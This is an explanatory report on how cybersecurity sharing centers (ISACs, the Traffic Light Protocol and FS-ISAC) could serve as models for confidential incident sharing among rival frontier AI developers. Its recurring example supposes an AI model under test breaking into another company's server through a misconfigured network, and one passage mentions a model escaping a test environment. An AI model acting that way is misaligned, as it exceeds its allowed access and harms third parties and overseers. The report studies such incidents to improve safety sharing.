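# Cybersecurity Information Sharing Centers as a Model for AI Incident Sharing Among Competing Developers

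## Why rival firms withhold incidents, and what a sharing center is

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, is a member organisation through which firms in one sector share security information in confidence. Banks, hospitals and energy companies all have such centers. Many members compete for the same customers, yet they tell each other about attacks, weaknesses in their systems and defences that failed. *About ISACs*, from the National Council of ISACs, describes the centers as trusted bodies, typically nonprofits, that the owners and operators of critical infrastructure set up for themselves. Most can send threat warnings at any hour.

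Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a similar problem. They build their models in broadly similar ways, so a failure that one of them finds may also exist in a rival's product. The rival could learn about it through a pool, a group of firms that share incident information under common rules, but the company that found the failure has good reasons to keep quiet. It is still unclear whether that company would share if it could decide, report by report, who sees its information and on what terms. Much of the evidence on this question comes from the older centers.

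### From a presidential directive to a general model

President Clinton made sharing centers government policy on 22 May 1998 in Presidential Decision Directive 63, which dealt with protecting power grids, banks, telephone networks and other systems the country depends on. A commission under Robert T. Marsh had already recommended such centers, according to *Information Sharing and Analysis Centres (ISACs)* (2017) from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The Clinton Administration's white paper on the directive (1998) gave few details about the institution and left its design to private companies. It would gather and analyse reports from industry, "sanitize" them by removing sensitive detail, and pass them on. It could resemble the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with plenty of technical expertise and no role in regulation or law enforcement.

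That last promise was in tension with another part of the plan, which allowed the center to send its sanitised reports both to industry and to the National Infrastructure Protection Center, a new FBI body whose duties included criminal investigation. Officials seem to have recognised this, because they ordered studies of companies' liability for taking part, legal obstacles to sharing and better protection for trade secrets. The same list includes "apparently innocuous information that, in the aggregate, it is unwise to disclose". All of these concerns have arisen again with AI.

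The government then asked each sector to form its own center. The first appeared in 1999, and telecommunications had one by early 2000, according to a fact sheet from NSTAC, the president's advisory committee on telecommunications security. By 2017, ENISA counted 23 sector centers in the American umbrella council.

American law also has a wider category, the Information Sharing and Analysis Organization (ISAO). The Homeland Security Act of 2002 defined it as "any formal or informal entity or collaboration" that gathers and analyses critical infrastructure information, as quoted in the history of NDISAC, the defence industry's center. In February 2015, President Obama's Executive Order 13691 (Federal Register, 2015) told the Secretary of Homeland Security to encourage new ISAOs and to have a nongovernmental body write voluntary standards for them. Members could organise by sector, region or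 "any other affinity", so a small group of AI companies could presumably form one. They might still have to show that they deal in critical infrastructure information, since the order kept the 2002 definition.

Europe later copied the model with some changes. A European center for the financial sector dates from 2008 and one for energy from 2015. ENISA found that European firms run their centers but expect the state to help, more with secretarial work and expert knowledge than with money.

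### How a center works

ENISA distinguishes three roles in a sharing center. A facilitator runs the secretariat, which handles logistics and keeps meetings regular. Members supply and receive the information, and in most centers they support the work through fees or donated staff time. Partners, such as university researchers or the police, attend only particular sessions. It helps if the secretariat has no commercial stake in the information shared. In Europe, a government cybersecurity agency often runs the secretariat, while the European energy center hires an outside organization to handle its administration.

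Members commonly share information through the center. The ISAO Standards Organization's *Introduction to Information Sharing* (2016), which came out of Obama's order, calls this hub-and-spoke. Suppose a bank's security team finds a malicious program on an employee's laptop. The team sends the center the file's digital fingerprint, the internet address the program contacted and an account of how it got in. Analysts at the center check the report, remove the bank's name if asked, and compare the details with other members' reports. Then they issue an alert, and the other banks block the file and the address, ideally before the attacker reaches them. The hope is for "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". The phrase is the security specialist Tony Sager's, and the *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2016) from NIST, the US standards agency, repeats it.

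The alternative is peer-to-peer sharing, in which each member sends information directly to the recipients it chooses. This gives the sender more control, but the number of relationships becomes hard to manage as the group grows.

Members usually sign a formal agreement before they see any shared information. ENISA recommends a non-disclosure agreement with penalties for breaking it, and most centers use colour labels to mark who may receive a report. Many also have a smaller group of members who see more technical detail than the rest. But in every interview ENISA held, the experts named personal relations as the most important source of trust, and ENISA advises firms to send the same people each time. It also says members should have the right to expel a firm that demonstrably does not share.

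Sector regulators are seldom members of sharing centers, because companies will not describe their weaknesses in front of someone who can fine them. Large security vendors also tend to stay out, since members suspect that vendors would use what they hear to make sales. An AI sharing center would face this second problem with every member, because each developer could use what it learns about a rival's failure to sell against that rival.

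### Why a firm keeps quiet

Everyone who reads an incident report benefits from it, but most of the burden falls on the firm that wrote it. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), which proposed incident sharing among other mechanisms, observed that a developer that discloses an incident damages its own reputation, and that the damage looks worse if the developer cannot trust competitors to disclose theirs. The paper called this "a classic collective action problem" and suggested that developers might send incidents anonymously to a trusted third party until regulators required disclosure.

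That argument depends heavily on the doubt about reciprocity. If a company expects its rivals to stay silent, disclosing its own incidents brings it bad press and little else. It is then sensible for each firm individually to free ride, which means taking information from the pool while contributing little or none. Economists have modelled this result formally, and it leaves all the firms less informed than they would like to be.

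Firms also withhold incidents to protect technical secrets. NIST warns that security logs and scan results can reveal what a firm is able to detect, so an attacker who obtains them can change approach. An AI developer has even more to lose, because explaining how a model escaped a test environment may require it to describe the environment, the model's abilities and perhaps an unannounced product.

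Firms also withhold incidents because of legal risk. A frank account of what went wrong is as useful to a plaintiff or regulator as it is to engineers at another company. NIST notes that executives and legal teams may restrict what a firm can share and in how much detail. Some of these restrictions protect legitimate interests, but arbitrary ones make the information late or useless. The Frontier Model Forum writes in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" once participants fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive edge. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it is describing its own members' fears.

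Competition law gives rivals a further reason to withhold incidents, because private exchanges of information between competitors attract the attention of antitrust regulators. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes an antitrust exemption for good-faith safety exchanges, modelled on the one that Congress gave to cybersecurity in 2015. Even if current law does not forbid such exchanges, the fear that it does may be enough for a cautious legal department to decide against taking part.

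Sharing also takes up the time of staff whom companies are reluctant to spare. ENISA ranked the shortage of skilled staff as the biggest challenge for centers, and better confidentiality rules would not fix it.

*FLARE-AI* (2026) surveyed flaw-reporting systems and found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Researchers who find a flaw must fill in many overlapping forms to notify everyone concerned. The survey may have missed confidential exchanges between companies, which would leave few traces. Demand for better sharing is easier to document. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked areas of work in AI security. They placed information and incident sharing second for importance, behind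 a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The panel was small, and people who rate sharing highly may still not want to be the first to share.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's brief helps distinguish three terms that people use loosely. Suppose an AI model under test gets into another company's server through a misconfigured network.

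- **Incident response**: the developer's engineers cut the connection, revoke the model's credentials and help the other company look for damage.
- **Incident reporting**: the developer sends formal notice to a government authority, because the event meets a threshold that the law sets.
- **Information sharing**: the developer's safety team tells rival developers which setting was wrong, so that they can check their own test networks.

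Incident response happens in real time. Reporting follows a defined event and usually goes one way, from a company to an authority. Sharing is continuous, takes place among peers, and is normally voluntary. ISACs exist mainly for sharing, although some also help with response.

The difference matters most for near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. If the misconfigured network had led to no harm, the incident might not have met any reporting threshold, but other developers could have learned the same lesson from it. The Forum argues that voluntary channels suit such cases better, and that a very broad duty to report would discourage companies from mentioning them. Its members would be subject to that duty, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow. Even so, the argument is plausible, because a firm that must report to the government whatever it tells its peers will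 probably tell them less. The drawback of voluntary sharing is that nobody outside the pool can check whether firms shared their near misses with it.

### Graded consent

If exposure keeps firms from reporting incidents, one remedy is to let the contributor, the firm that supplies a report, limit that exposure. Under graded consent, the contributor makes four choices for each report.

| Choice | What the contributor decides | A strict setting | An open setting |
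|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Who may read the report | Two named companies | Every member |
| Attribution | Whether its name stays attached | Only the secretariat knows | Named to all readers |
| Permitted use | What readers may do with the content | Repair their own systems | Any safety research |
| Onward transfer | How far the report may travel after that, including to government | No further | Other centers and named agencies |

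The phrase describes a feature that several systems have in part and is not an official label. NIST covers nearly the full set by telling organisations to list approved recipients, say whether anyone may name the source, set rules for removing sensitive details and mark how recipients must handle the material. The ISAO Standards Organization asks centers to decide whether members may pass information outside, and tells them to respect an "information owner's prerogative" to give up anonymity. The Frontier Model Forum lets recipients use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. Transfer to government, which falls under the fourth choice, deserves separate mention because the 1998 plan had the FBI on the distribution list from the start.

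Each setting has a drawback for somebody. NIST points out that readers trust an unsigned report less, and that they cannot tell whether two unsigned reports come from the same source. A worse problem in small pools is re-identification, which means working out who sent an anonymous report. The Forum had six member companies in May 2026. Any member that receives an anonymous report can rule itself out, which leaves five candidates, and the technical details may well narrow those to one. A promise to remove names does not prevent this, and the contributor's terms do not bind anyone who never agreed to them, such as a court.

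### Join, contribute, stay

A sharing mechanism has to get reluctant firms to join, to contribute, and to stay after something goes wrong, such as a leak, a lawsuit or a change in the law. Success at one is little evidence of success at the others. Membership lists show which firms joined, but a member that only reads the alerts is a free rider. Counts of reports measure contribution, and the share of members who send them measures it better. What members did after a shock is the most useful evidence of whether they stay. The same test applies to a banking center, a European energy group or a pool of AI developers.

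Centers seldom publish figures good enough to show the value of graded consent. ENISA states that twenty years of American experience show that ISACs are effective, but concedes in the same study that most centers struggle to evaluate themselves and that clear measures of success are hard to find. Membership growth is a particularly poor guide because firms also join when a law pushes them to, when their peers have joined, or when membership costs less than buying the same intelligence. Crediting graded consent would require evidence that firms share more when they have control over their reports than when they lack it, with those other pressures roughly equal.

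## The Traffic Light Protocol: how a contributor limits who sees a report

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a standard set of colour labels for reports. It covers two of the four choices in graded consent: who may read a report, and how far recipients may share it. The contributor puts a colour on the report to show recipients whom they may share it with, so they don't have to ask each time whether a colleague or customer may see it.

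### From a British government office to an international standard

The protocol came from the UK government's National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre (NISCC). Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates* dates it to 1999. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency, describes nearly two decades of use, which points to the early 2000s. Thomas Millar, a co-chair of the group that maintains the standard, explained in APNIC's *Enhancing Traffic Light Protocol with IEP* (2018) that the labels were meant to start sharing in small groups drawn from different organisations. He contrasted them with intelligence agencies' markings, which are meant to keep information from anyone without clearance.

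Stikvoort (2009), in *ISTLP*, adapted the British rules for a network of accredited incident response teams. The adapted rules used four colours: RED, AMBER, GREEN and WHITE. They were designed for frequent sharing in person, so visiting speakers had to leave the room before anyone discussed RED information.

Many teams wrote their own slightly different definitions. FIRST, the international association of incident response teams, began to standardise them in 2015. Its working group drafted common definitions at a conference in Seoul in June 2016, and FIRST published version 1.0 that August. Version 2.0, published in August 2022 after consultation with more than 50 specialists, renamed WHITE as CLEAR and added a stricter form of AMBER, the colour that critics had found most ambiguous. INCIBE's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a page from Spain's cybersecurity institute, still lists 2.0 as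 the current version. Some centers use local variants. For example, the banks' center keeps WHITE on its label sheet and has no stricter AMBER.

The number of FIRST teams using TLP, which Millar cited as a sign of its value, is evidence only of adoption. A team can adopt the labels without contributing more reports than before.

### One incident under five labels

FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the text of the standard, counts four labels and treats AMBER+STRICT as a variant of AMBER. In practice it works as a fifth. The definitions depend on three ordinary words with special meanings:

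- An **organisation** is a group with formal membership and common policies, such as a company.
- Its **clients** are those who receive cybersecurity services from it.
- A **community** is a looser group with shared goals and informal trust, which can be as large as all the security practitioners in a country.

Suppose six AI developers have formed a pool with a small secretariat. A model that Developer A is testing gets into a hosting company's server through a misconfigured network, and A's engineers write a two-page report that names the faulty setting and explains how the model found it. If A chooses the strictest label, it describes the incident on a call with one engineer each from Developers B and C. It sends the report to the secretariat if it chooses any of the other four labels.

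| Label | Who may receive the information | Who learns of A's incident |
|---|---|---|
| RED | The individual recipients and nobody else | The two engineers on the call, who may not tell their own colleagues |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The secretariat's staff; the other five developers hear nothing unless A gives permission |
| AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients | The relevant staff at all five other developers, and any clients of theirs who need the warning to protect themselves |
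| GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | All of the above, plus security staff at AI companies outside the pool, academic researchers and government cyber teams |
| CLEAR | Anyone, subject to copyright | Everyone, including journalists, customers and attackers |

The largest step for A is from AMBER+STRICT to AMBER, which raises the number of rivals who learn of the incident from none to five. Under CISA's instructions for sharing centers, a center's management may pass an AMBER report to all members if the contributor sent it to the center, but it needs the contributor's permission to do the same with an AMBER+STRICT report. FIRST's own wording is less clear because it allows an "organisation" to be as broad as all the members of an information sharing body, so a secretariat could argue that AMBER+STRICT already covers the whole pool. A cautious contributor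 would agree in writing on what AMBER+STRICT covers before sending anything.

No TLP colour limits a report to Developers B and D. Developer A can do that by sending the report directly to those two companies as AMBER+STRICT, or by adding a note that names the permitted readers. FIRST lets the source add such restrictions and requires recipients to follow them. A note defining the community is also wise with GREEN, because recipients may otherwise assume that it means the entire cybersecurity community, which is probably far more people than an AI developer has in mind.

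A report marked AMBER can also spread further than the contributor intended. If Developer B passes the report to a client as AMBER, and the client passes it to a security supplier on the same terms, the supplier can give it to its own clients, and so on. CISA warns that this would make AMBER the same as GREEN. Its solution is for B to relabel the report AMBER+STRICT before sending it to the client.

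A contributor can loosen a label later. The Dutch government's cybersecurity center, the NCSC, has a form for this, the *Template Ambering form* (2020). A member first describes an incident as RED at an ISAC meeting, where only those present may use the information. Someone then writes up how the attack worked, how it was detected and repaired, and what was learned. This document is labeled AMBER, so participants can take it back to their companies or send it to other ISACs. In the example, A could tell the full story on a call and let a shorter account circulate a week later. But the Dutch form has a space for the name of the person or organization that shared the incident, so changing the label does not by itself make a report anonymous.

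### What the colours leave out

Millar wrote that TLP "really only answers the question 'Who may I share this with?'" TLP does not specify whether recipients may name the source or what they may do with the content.

FIRST responded with a second standard, the Information Exchange Policy (IEP), which software can read and attach to each report. *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition* (MacDonald, McKitrick and Kaeo, 2019) combines a TLP colour with further settings. The contributor chooses whether recipients may, must or must not name it when they pass the report on. It also chooses one of five levels of permitted use. At the lowest level, recipients should only read the report. At the second, they must contact the contributor before acting. The third permits only actions that nobody outside the recipient's own network can see, the fourth also permits passive steps outside that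 network, and the fifth permits any action. The contributor can also set an end date, require encryption when recipients send the report on, and forbid resale.

In the example, Developer B could not warn the hosting company about the break-in under AMBER unless that company were B's client. Developer A, as the source of the report, could warn it because the labels restrict only recipients. One IEP setting would allow B's warning too, by letting the contributor permit recipients to notify an affected party, who then receives only the part of the report that concerns it.

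IEP suits the AI case less well on commercial use. It was written with attackers in mind, and its five levels mostly govern whether an outsider could notice the recipient's response. The middle level allows actions visible only on the recipient's internal network, so a rival could use A's report to improve its own product. The ban on resale covers only unmodified copies, so a recipient may sell what it derives from the report. A pool of competitors would have to write its own rule against such uses. Millar also expected the first teams to adopt IEP to be at a disadvantage, because few others would be ready to implement it.

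The Chatham House Rule, devised in 1927 by the London institute of that name, is the older solution for spoken information. Under the Rule, participants "are free to use the information received", but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else present. This is almost the reverse of RED, which lets listeners know who spoke but stops them from repeating what they heard. If A's engineer described the faulty setting at a meeting under the Rule alone, Developer B could publish a warning about that setting the next day, provided it did not reveal the source. FIRST permits groups to combine the Rule with a colour, which would both hide A's name and limit the audience. According to ENISA's *Chatham rules*, many ISACs apply the Rule to particularly sensitive conversations, and having each member sign it at the start adds some useful formality.

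The Rule hides the speaker from outsiders, but everyone in the room still knows who spoke. The secretariat is usually responsible for hiding a contributor's identity from other members. Under the operating rules of CI-ISAC (2026), Australia's center for critical infrastructure, members send information to the center, which anonymises it before its analysts process it. Members are told not to send certain "sensitive elements", such as legally privileged material, proprietary information and detailed descriptions of their systems. If a member suffers a breach that exposes the center's confidential information, it must report this to the center within 30 days. The center then warns any other member whose sensitive information has leaked, and takes all reasonable steps to obscure who made the report.

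CI-ISAC therefore makes every submission anonymous. REN-ISAC, the American center for research and education networks, lets members choose, which is closer to graded consent. Under its *Information Sharing Policy* (2018), a member that does not want attribution can send its report to the staff and ask them to forward it without the member's name.

Removing a name is easier when the incident involves an outside attacker. MM-ISAC's *Guide to Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from the mining and metals center, advises anonymous contributors to concentrate on the attacker's internet addresses, malicious files and tactics, which need not reveal much about the victim. A's case has no outside attacker. The other developers need an account of A's own test network and model, and CI-ISAC's rules would probably keep much of that out of the report. MacDonald and colleagues warn about re-identification even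 under IEP's strictest attribution setting, and a pool of six makes re-identification easier.

### Government access

Government access is harder to control, because officials who receive a report may also enforce laws that override its label. If A sends its report to a government cyber agency as AMBER, CISA's guide lets the agency's staff re-mark it as AMBER+STRICT and pass it to national security partner agencies and regional governments that need to know. If A objects to this, it would have to say so in a note on the report.

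Even then, legislation would override the note. Both FIRST and CISA state that the labels do not affect freedom of information laws. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) promised that federal agencies would follow the markings on voluntarily shared information "when not in conflict with existing law or policy". In *Doubling Down on Trusted Partnerships*, Coker (2024), then National Cyber Director, explained that the government had to be clearer about how it treats information shared in confidence. The promise was probably worth making, but the exception for "policy" is wide because an administration can change its policies without Congress.

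Centers have procedures to try to soften the effect of legal demands, but these only allow time for an objection. A CI-ISAC member that must disclose another's confidential information has to disclose as little as possible, give reasonable notice where the law allows it, and help the owner seek a protective order. REN-ISAC tells members who receive a subpoena or public records request to contact its directors before responding and discuss whether there are grounds to narrow or contest it.

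### What makes recipients comply

The labels are not law, so compliance depends on contracts, the threat of expulsion and concern for reputation. CI-ISAC uses all three. Its rules extend the membership agreement, and any breach of them is a material breach of that agreement. A member has six months to make a complaint and must pay for the mediator. If the case goes to arbitration, the arbitrator can make the offender publicly admit the breach and recommend that the board end the offender's membership. By their own terms, the rules are not a contract on which a member can sue for damages, but they leave other legal remedies open. REN-ISAC's penalties range from a reminder of the policy through counselling and reprimand to loss of membership.

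Expulsion from a pool might harm an AI developer less than the leak harmed its rival. The leaker can also be hard to identify, though Microsoft managed it in 2012. Microsoft runs a programme that gives security firms early details of flaws in its products, under a non-disclosure agreement instead of TLP. Its *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that an investigation had traced a breach of that agreement to a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech, and that Microsoft had removed the firm from the programme.

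The American water utilities' center, WaterISAC, had a worse experience in 2026, when an AMBER report it had sent to members leaked to the press. The report, sent on Monday 27 July, was about cyberattacks on water utilities in Minnesota. By Thursday, *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (Greenberg, 2026) had described its contents in WIRED. A second outlet had a copy by Friday, and *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the memo mentioned Iran without directly presenting evidence that Iran was responsible. In a notice to members, WaterISAC (2026) denied leaking the report but did not say who had. It also asked WIRED to correct any suggestion that it was the source, and attached its guidelines on the labels. Under AMBER, every member could show the report to colleagues and clients who needed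 it, so a very large number of people may have been able to leak it.

In an earlier leak, an FBI alert about possible hacking of election databases, also marked AMBER, reached the press in August 2016. Rosenzweig (2016), in *The Wages of Information Sharing Sin*, thought that this disclosure might have done little damage and that the public had a fair claim to the information. He still predicted that the long-term consequences "can only be bad", because leaks make the owners of information less willing to share it. His prediction is plausible, but he offered no figures on sharing before and after a leak.

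Microsoft's later conduct is better evidence of how a contributor reacts to a suspected leak. In July 2025 the company investigated whether a leak from the same programme had led to a wave of attacks on its SharePoint software. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025), it then limited access for participants in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, reported that these firms would now get only general written descriptions, without sample code showing how to exploit a flaw. Because Microsoft could decide what each group of recipients saw, it could give some of them less instead of closing the programme. This is one case, and an unusually favourable one, because Microsoft owns the programme and sets its terms. A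 developer sharing reports among equals would have less freedom to cut off one member.

### Marking too tightly

Contributors may choose a stricter label than they need. MM-ISAC complains that many threat analysts come from government and intelligence work and "overclassify by default". It also describes security vendors that put AMBER+STRICT on material copied from public news articles to make it seem more valuable. The guide gives no counts, so these claims rest on an experienced practitioner's observations.

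By contrast, when WaterISAC adopted TLP in January 2025, it described CLEAR and GREEN as common in its products, AMBER as less common, AMBER+STRICT as rare and RED as very rare (WaterISAC, 2025). But these are a center's labels for its own bulletins, and a center exists to spread information, so we can infer little from them about how a company would label a report of its own failure.

Contributors have an incentive to choose strict labels. If A marks its report AMBER+STRICT when AMBER would have been safe, A loses nothing, but five other developers may leave the same setting uncorrected. A center can counter this through its default label for reports that arrive without one. Australia's CI-ISAC makes AMBER the default in its *Traffic Light Protocol Designations* (2023). REN-ISAC, which has its own categories, is stricter. Its members may pass unmarked information to colleagues only for a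 specific protective action, not for general awareness. CISA is looser about conversations, where listeners should treat anything without a label as CLEAR. If an engineer from A forgot to give a label at a meeting, the remarks would be confidential under the Australian default but public under the American one. For a pool of AI developers, a default of AMBER would send each unlabelled report to every member, while AMBER+STRICT would keep it with the secretariat until someone asked about sharing it.

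## FS-ISAC: how competing banks share attack data

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is the leading example of direct competitors sharing security information. JPMorganChase, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo compete for many of the same customers, and all four have people on its board. FS-ISAC also gives contributors much of the control they would have under graded consent, so its record should offer some clues about whether that control matters.

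### Members, dues and governance

FS-ISAC began in 1999 as a not-for-profit organisation. A blog post from the security vendor Bitdefender, *Cybersecurity Intelligence Sharing Unpopular Among Most Enterprises*, puts its membership at about 40 just after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By October 2019 it had nearly 7,000 member institutions in more than 70 jurisdictions, according to a newsletter from PCBB (2019), which serves community banks. The latest figure, in FS-ISAC's *Year in Review 2025* (2026), is more than 5,000 firms in 75 countries. Members may have left or merged since 2019, or the two sources may have counted different things. On either count, thousands of competing firms have chosen to join.

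Members pay annual dues based on their exposure to cyber risk. FS-ISAC's *A Global Community Protecting the Global Economy* (2023) lists assets, revenue and clearing customers among the criteria. Valerie Abend, then chief executive, said in a 2026 interview that the center takes no money from the public authorities it works with (FS-ISAC, *Valerie Abend Where Trust Meets Action*). The members elect a board, which sets strategy. FS-ISAC's *Board of Directors* lists 17 people. Sixteen come from member firms, including the chair, who is from TD Bank. The other is John Denning, who became interim chief executive on 4 September 2026, succeeding Abend (FS-ISAC, 2026).

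Only regulated financial firms and their trade associations can be full members. Security vendors may take part under a separate agreement but have no access to the members' alerts or chat platform. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, in force since 2022, also bar regulators and supervisors from the center's channels, except for authorised staff who need the information for purposes such as protecting the regulator's own systems. A cautious bank would want to know what stops those staff from sharing it with the bank's examiners. FS-ISAC runs a separate forum, CERES, for central banks and regulators.

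### One report, from a bank to its rivals

Suppose employees at Bank A receive emails that link to a fake copy of the bank's login page, and one employee enters a password. Bank A's security team records the sender's address, the address of the fake page and what the attacker did with the password. The team does not have to share any of this with FS-ISAC, whose Operating Rules make contribution voluntary for every member.

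If Bank A decides to share, it can send the report to the center's analysts, post it to a members' email list or enter it in SHARE, the center's app for alerts. Software confirms who sent the report, extracts technical traces such as internet addresses, and compares them with earlier reports and commercial databases. Analysts assess the report and prepare it for release as an alert. The alert goes to preset groups of members, which the center may define by region, size or shared interest. At Bank B, an employee reads the alert. Bank C has paid for an automated feed, so its systems can block the addresses without an employee reading the alert.

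The alert does not name Bank A unless the bank explicitly agrees. Readers can still assume it came from a genuine source, because the center checked the sender before removing the name. This partly answers the usual doubt about unsigned reports, which participants also raised at a workshop recorded in the ISAO Standards Organization's *Breakout Session The What* (2016). The promise of anonymity covers alerts in SHARE. An employee of Bank A who describes the attack on the chat platform should not count on the same protection, and Bank A has a right to obtain everything its employees post there.

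The four choices in graded consent look like this under FS-ISAC's rules:

| Choice | If Bank A gives no instructions | What Bank A can change |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The report counts as AMBER, and the center sends the alert to preset groups of members | It can choose RED and specify the recipients, or choose a looser label |
| Attribution | The SHARE alert carries no name | It can agree to be named |
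| Permitted use | Recipients may use the report to reduce risk in their own organisations | The rules offer no setting for this |
| Onward transfer | Recipients may pass it to service providers who are under a duty of confidentiality; the center gives nothing to government | It can let the center pass the report to government, still without its name |

Bank A therefore controls three of the four, while the limit on use is the same for everyone. The defaults are fairly strict, so an analyst who sends a report without making any choices still has some protection. SecurityWeek described the same two safeguards in its coverage of the center several years earlier: anonymity for members that require it, and no transfer to government without the member's approval.

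Removing a firm's name from a report also hides its identity better here than in a pool of six, since thousands of firms could have sent a report about a fake login page. But size may weaken trust. Computer Weekly's *Building resilient cyber threat intelligence communities*, written by a practitioner, warns that too large a group may hinder sharing and that too small a group can miss a broad impact. FS-ISAC contains smaller communities for insurers, payment firms, community banks and others, which together have about 24,000 participants.

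### What recipients may not do

Bank B may not sell Bank A's confidential information or pass it to an outsider unless the rules or Bank A allow it. Inside Bank B, only people who need the information may see it. They must return it when they no longer need it or when Bank A asks, as far as the law permits. They must tell FS-ISAC at once if they lose it. If Bank B leaves the center, the restrictions on AMBER and RED material still apply. If a court orders Bank B to hand over the report, it must try to give advance notice, as members of the Australian center must.

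The limit on use matters most between rivals. Bank B may use the report only to protect itself, which seems to rule out telling Bank A's customers that their money is safer elsewhere, though FS-ISAC doesn't say so explicitly. The Australian center, CI-ISAC, is more explicit about one such case. Its *CI ISAC Operating Rules v6.0* (2026) requires a member that accidentally obtains another's sensitive information to destroy it and discreetly tell the owner "without seeking any unfair advantage".

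FS-ISAC's competition rules are much more explicit. Members may not discuss their own or any other firm's prices, sales, terms or plans, including those of suppliers. Nobody may use the center to recommend that members jointly boycott or adopt a product, and each bank must decide for itself how the shared information affects its purchases. The board reviews any breach and may end the offender's membership, and a firm removed this way forfeits its remaining fees for the year.

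The Operating Rules list expulsion as a penalty only for breaches of the competition rules, although the membership agreement may contain other penalties. If Bank B leaked Bank A's report and the two could not settle the matter, the dispute would go to binding arbitration in New York, Paris or Singapore. Neither bank could reveal the arbitration's existence without the other's written consent, unless the law required it. This confidentiality probably makes a victim more willing to complain, but other members may never learn whether a leaker suffered any consequences, and outsiders cannot count the violations.

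### Who contributes and who only reads

*Year in Review 2025* lists in-person attendance of about 5,000 at the center's events and about 2,000 press articles that cited the center. It does not say how many reports members sent or what share of members sent one. FS-ISAC probably has these figures, since its rules define a member submission and exclude publicly available information unless the member can link it to an incident of its own. Auto Remarketing's *FS-ISAC*, a trade-press article, reported that sharing had risen by 60%, but a few very active banks could have produced all of that increase.

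Participants do not have to share intelligence. American community banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can choose to receive only the alerts that the center considers critical to the whole sector, and those that do so don't use the members' platforms. Full members can also read without contributing, because the rules set no minimum. Contributing does bring a modest reward, as the center considers a person's sharing activity when it fills the regional committees that set the sector's threat level. Abend was still asking members in 2026 to share intelligence "in real time", which suggests that they were sharing less, or later, than the center wanted.

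The best survey evidence comes from Switzerland. *To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019) studied the closed user group of the Swiss national center, MELANI-net, whose members were senior security managers at banks, energy companies, hospitals, government bodies and other organisations. The questionnaire went to all 424 members and ran from 12 October to 1 December 2017, and 262 (62%) responded.

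The members believed in sharing more than they practised it. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, they scored 4.10 on statements that sharing is useful but only 2.68 on statements that they shared frequently. When asked how often they commented on information others had shared, their average answer fell between "rarely" (less than 10% of the times they could have) and "occasionally" (about 30%). Complete refusal seems to have been unusual. Of the 237 people in one of the statistical models, 12, or about 5%, had the lowest possible score for frequency. The true proportion of passive members may well be higher, because people who ignore a center's alerts are also likely to ignore its questionnaires.

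Time and effort were the clearest barrier. Members who found sharing laborious reported sharing less often and commenting less, though the correlation with frequency was weak, at about −0.22. Members who expected others to help them in return shared more. Neither the hope of a better reputation among colleagues nor the member's industry made a measurable difference, so bankers did not measurably differ from other members.

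These results raise doubts about graded consent. Swiss members could already decide whether to share and with whom, yet on average they shared only moderately. Adding more choices might reduce sharing further, since Mermoud and colleagues expected that having many rules for labelling and handling information would slow it down. A contributor who must make four decisions about every report may put off submitting it. FS-ISAC's defaults avoid most of this work, and a pool of AI developers could use similar defaults.

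However, the survey can show only association, not cause, because it recorded what people said about their own behaviour at one point in time and had no comparison group without control over the audience. It also provides little evidence about the fear of rivals. The most useful item here would have been the questionnaire's statement that colleagues would not take advantage of shared knowledge. The researchers dropped it, reasonably for their purposes, because the answers did not fit statistically with those to the other statements about trust.

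Firms outside such centers share much less. Bitdefender's post cites a 2015 survey of just over 500 executives from American businesses, law enforcement and government agencies, in which only 25% took part in any sharing of security information. Banking was among the sectors most likely to share.

### Large members and small ones

Small firms depend heavily on the information large ones share. Al Berg, the security chief of Liquidnet, a trading company, told a SmartBrief forum that information from other organisations can be a "force multiplier" for his own. FS-ISAC has similarly said, according to the technology news site DIGIT, that when large institutions in strictly regulated markets share information, they strengthen firms elsewhere that have fewer resources.

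In a narrow sense many of these small firms are free riders, but large banks have good reasons to tolerate them. Sending an alert to one more reader takes almost no extra effort. A small bank with better defences is also less likely to become a route into its partners' systems, and it poses little threat to JPMorganChase's business. But six AI developers would all be major competitors of one another, so a member that read reports without contributing any would gain an advantage over the firms that shared them.

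An obvious criticism of FS-ISAC is that a center that relies so much on large banks will serve them best, and parts of its structure support this. Nearly all its board members come from very large institutions. It divides members into tiers based partly on size and reserves its monthly meeting of security chiefs for the top four tiers. In 2016 it set up the Financial Systemic Analysis & Resilience Center to analyse risks to the financial system as a whole. Fortune's *U.S. Banking Group Forms Unit Aimed at Reducing Cyber Risk* (2016) reported that the new unit came out of a meeting that involved the six biggest American banks and several custody banks. Ten years later, Abend seemed to accept part of the criticism when she asked members who write guidance to explain how it would work in a smaller firm as well as a large one.

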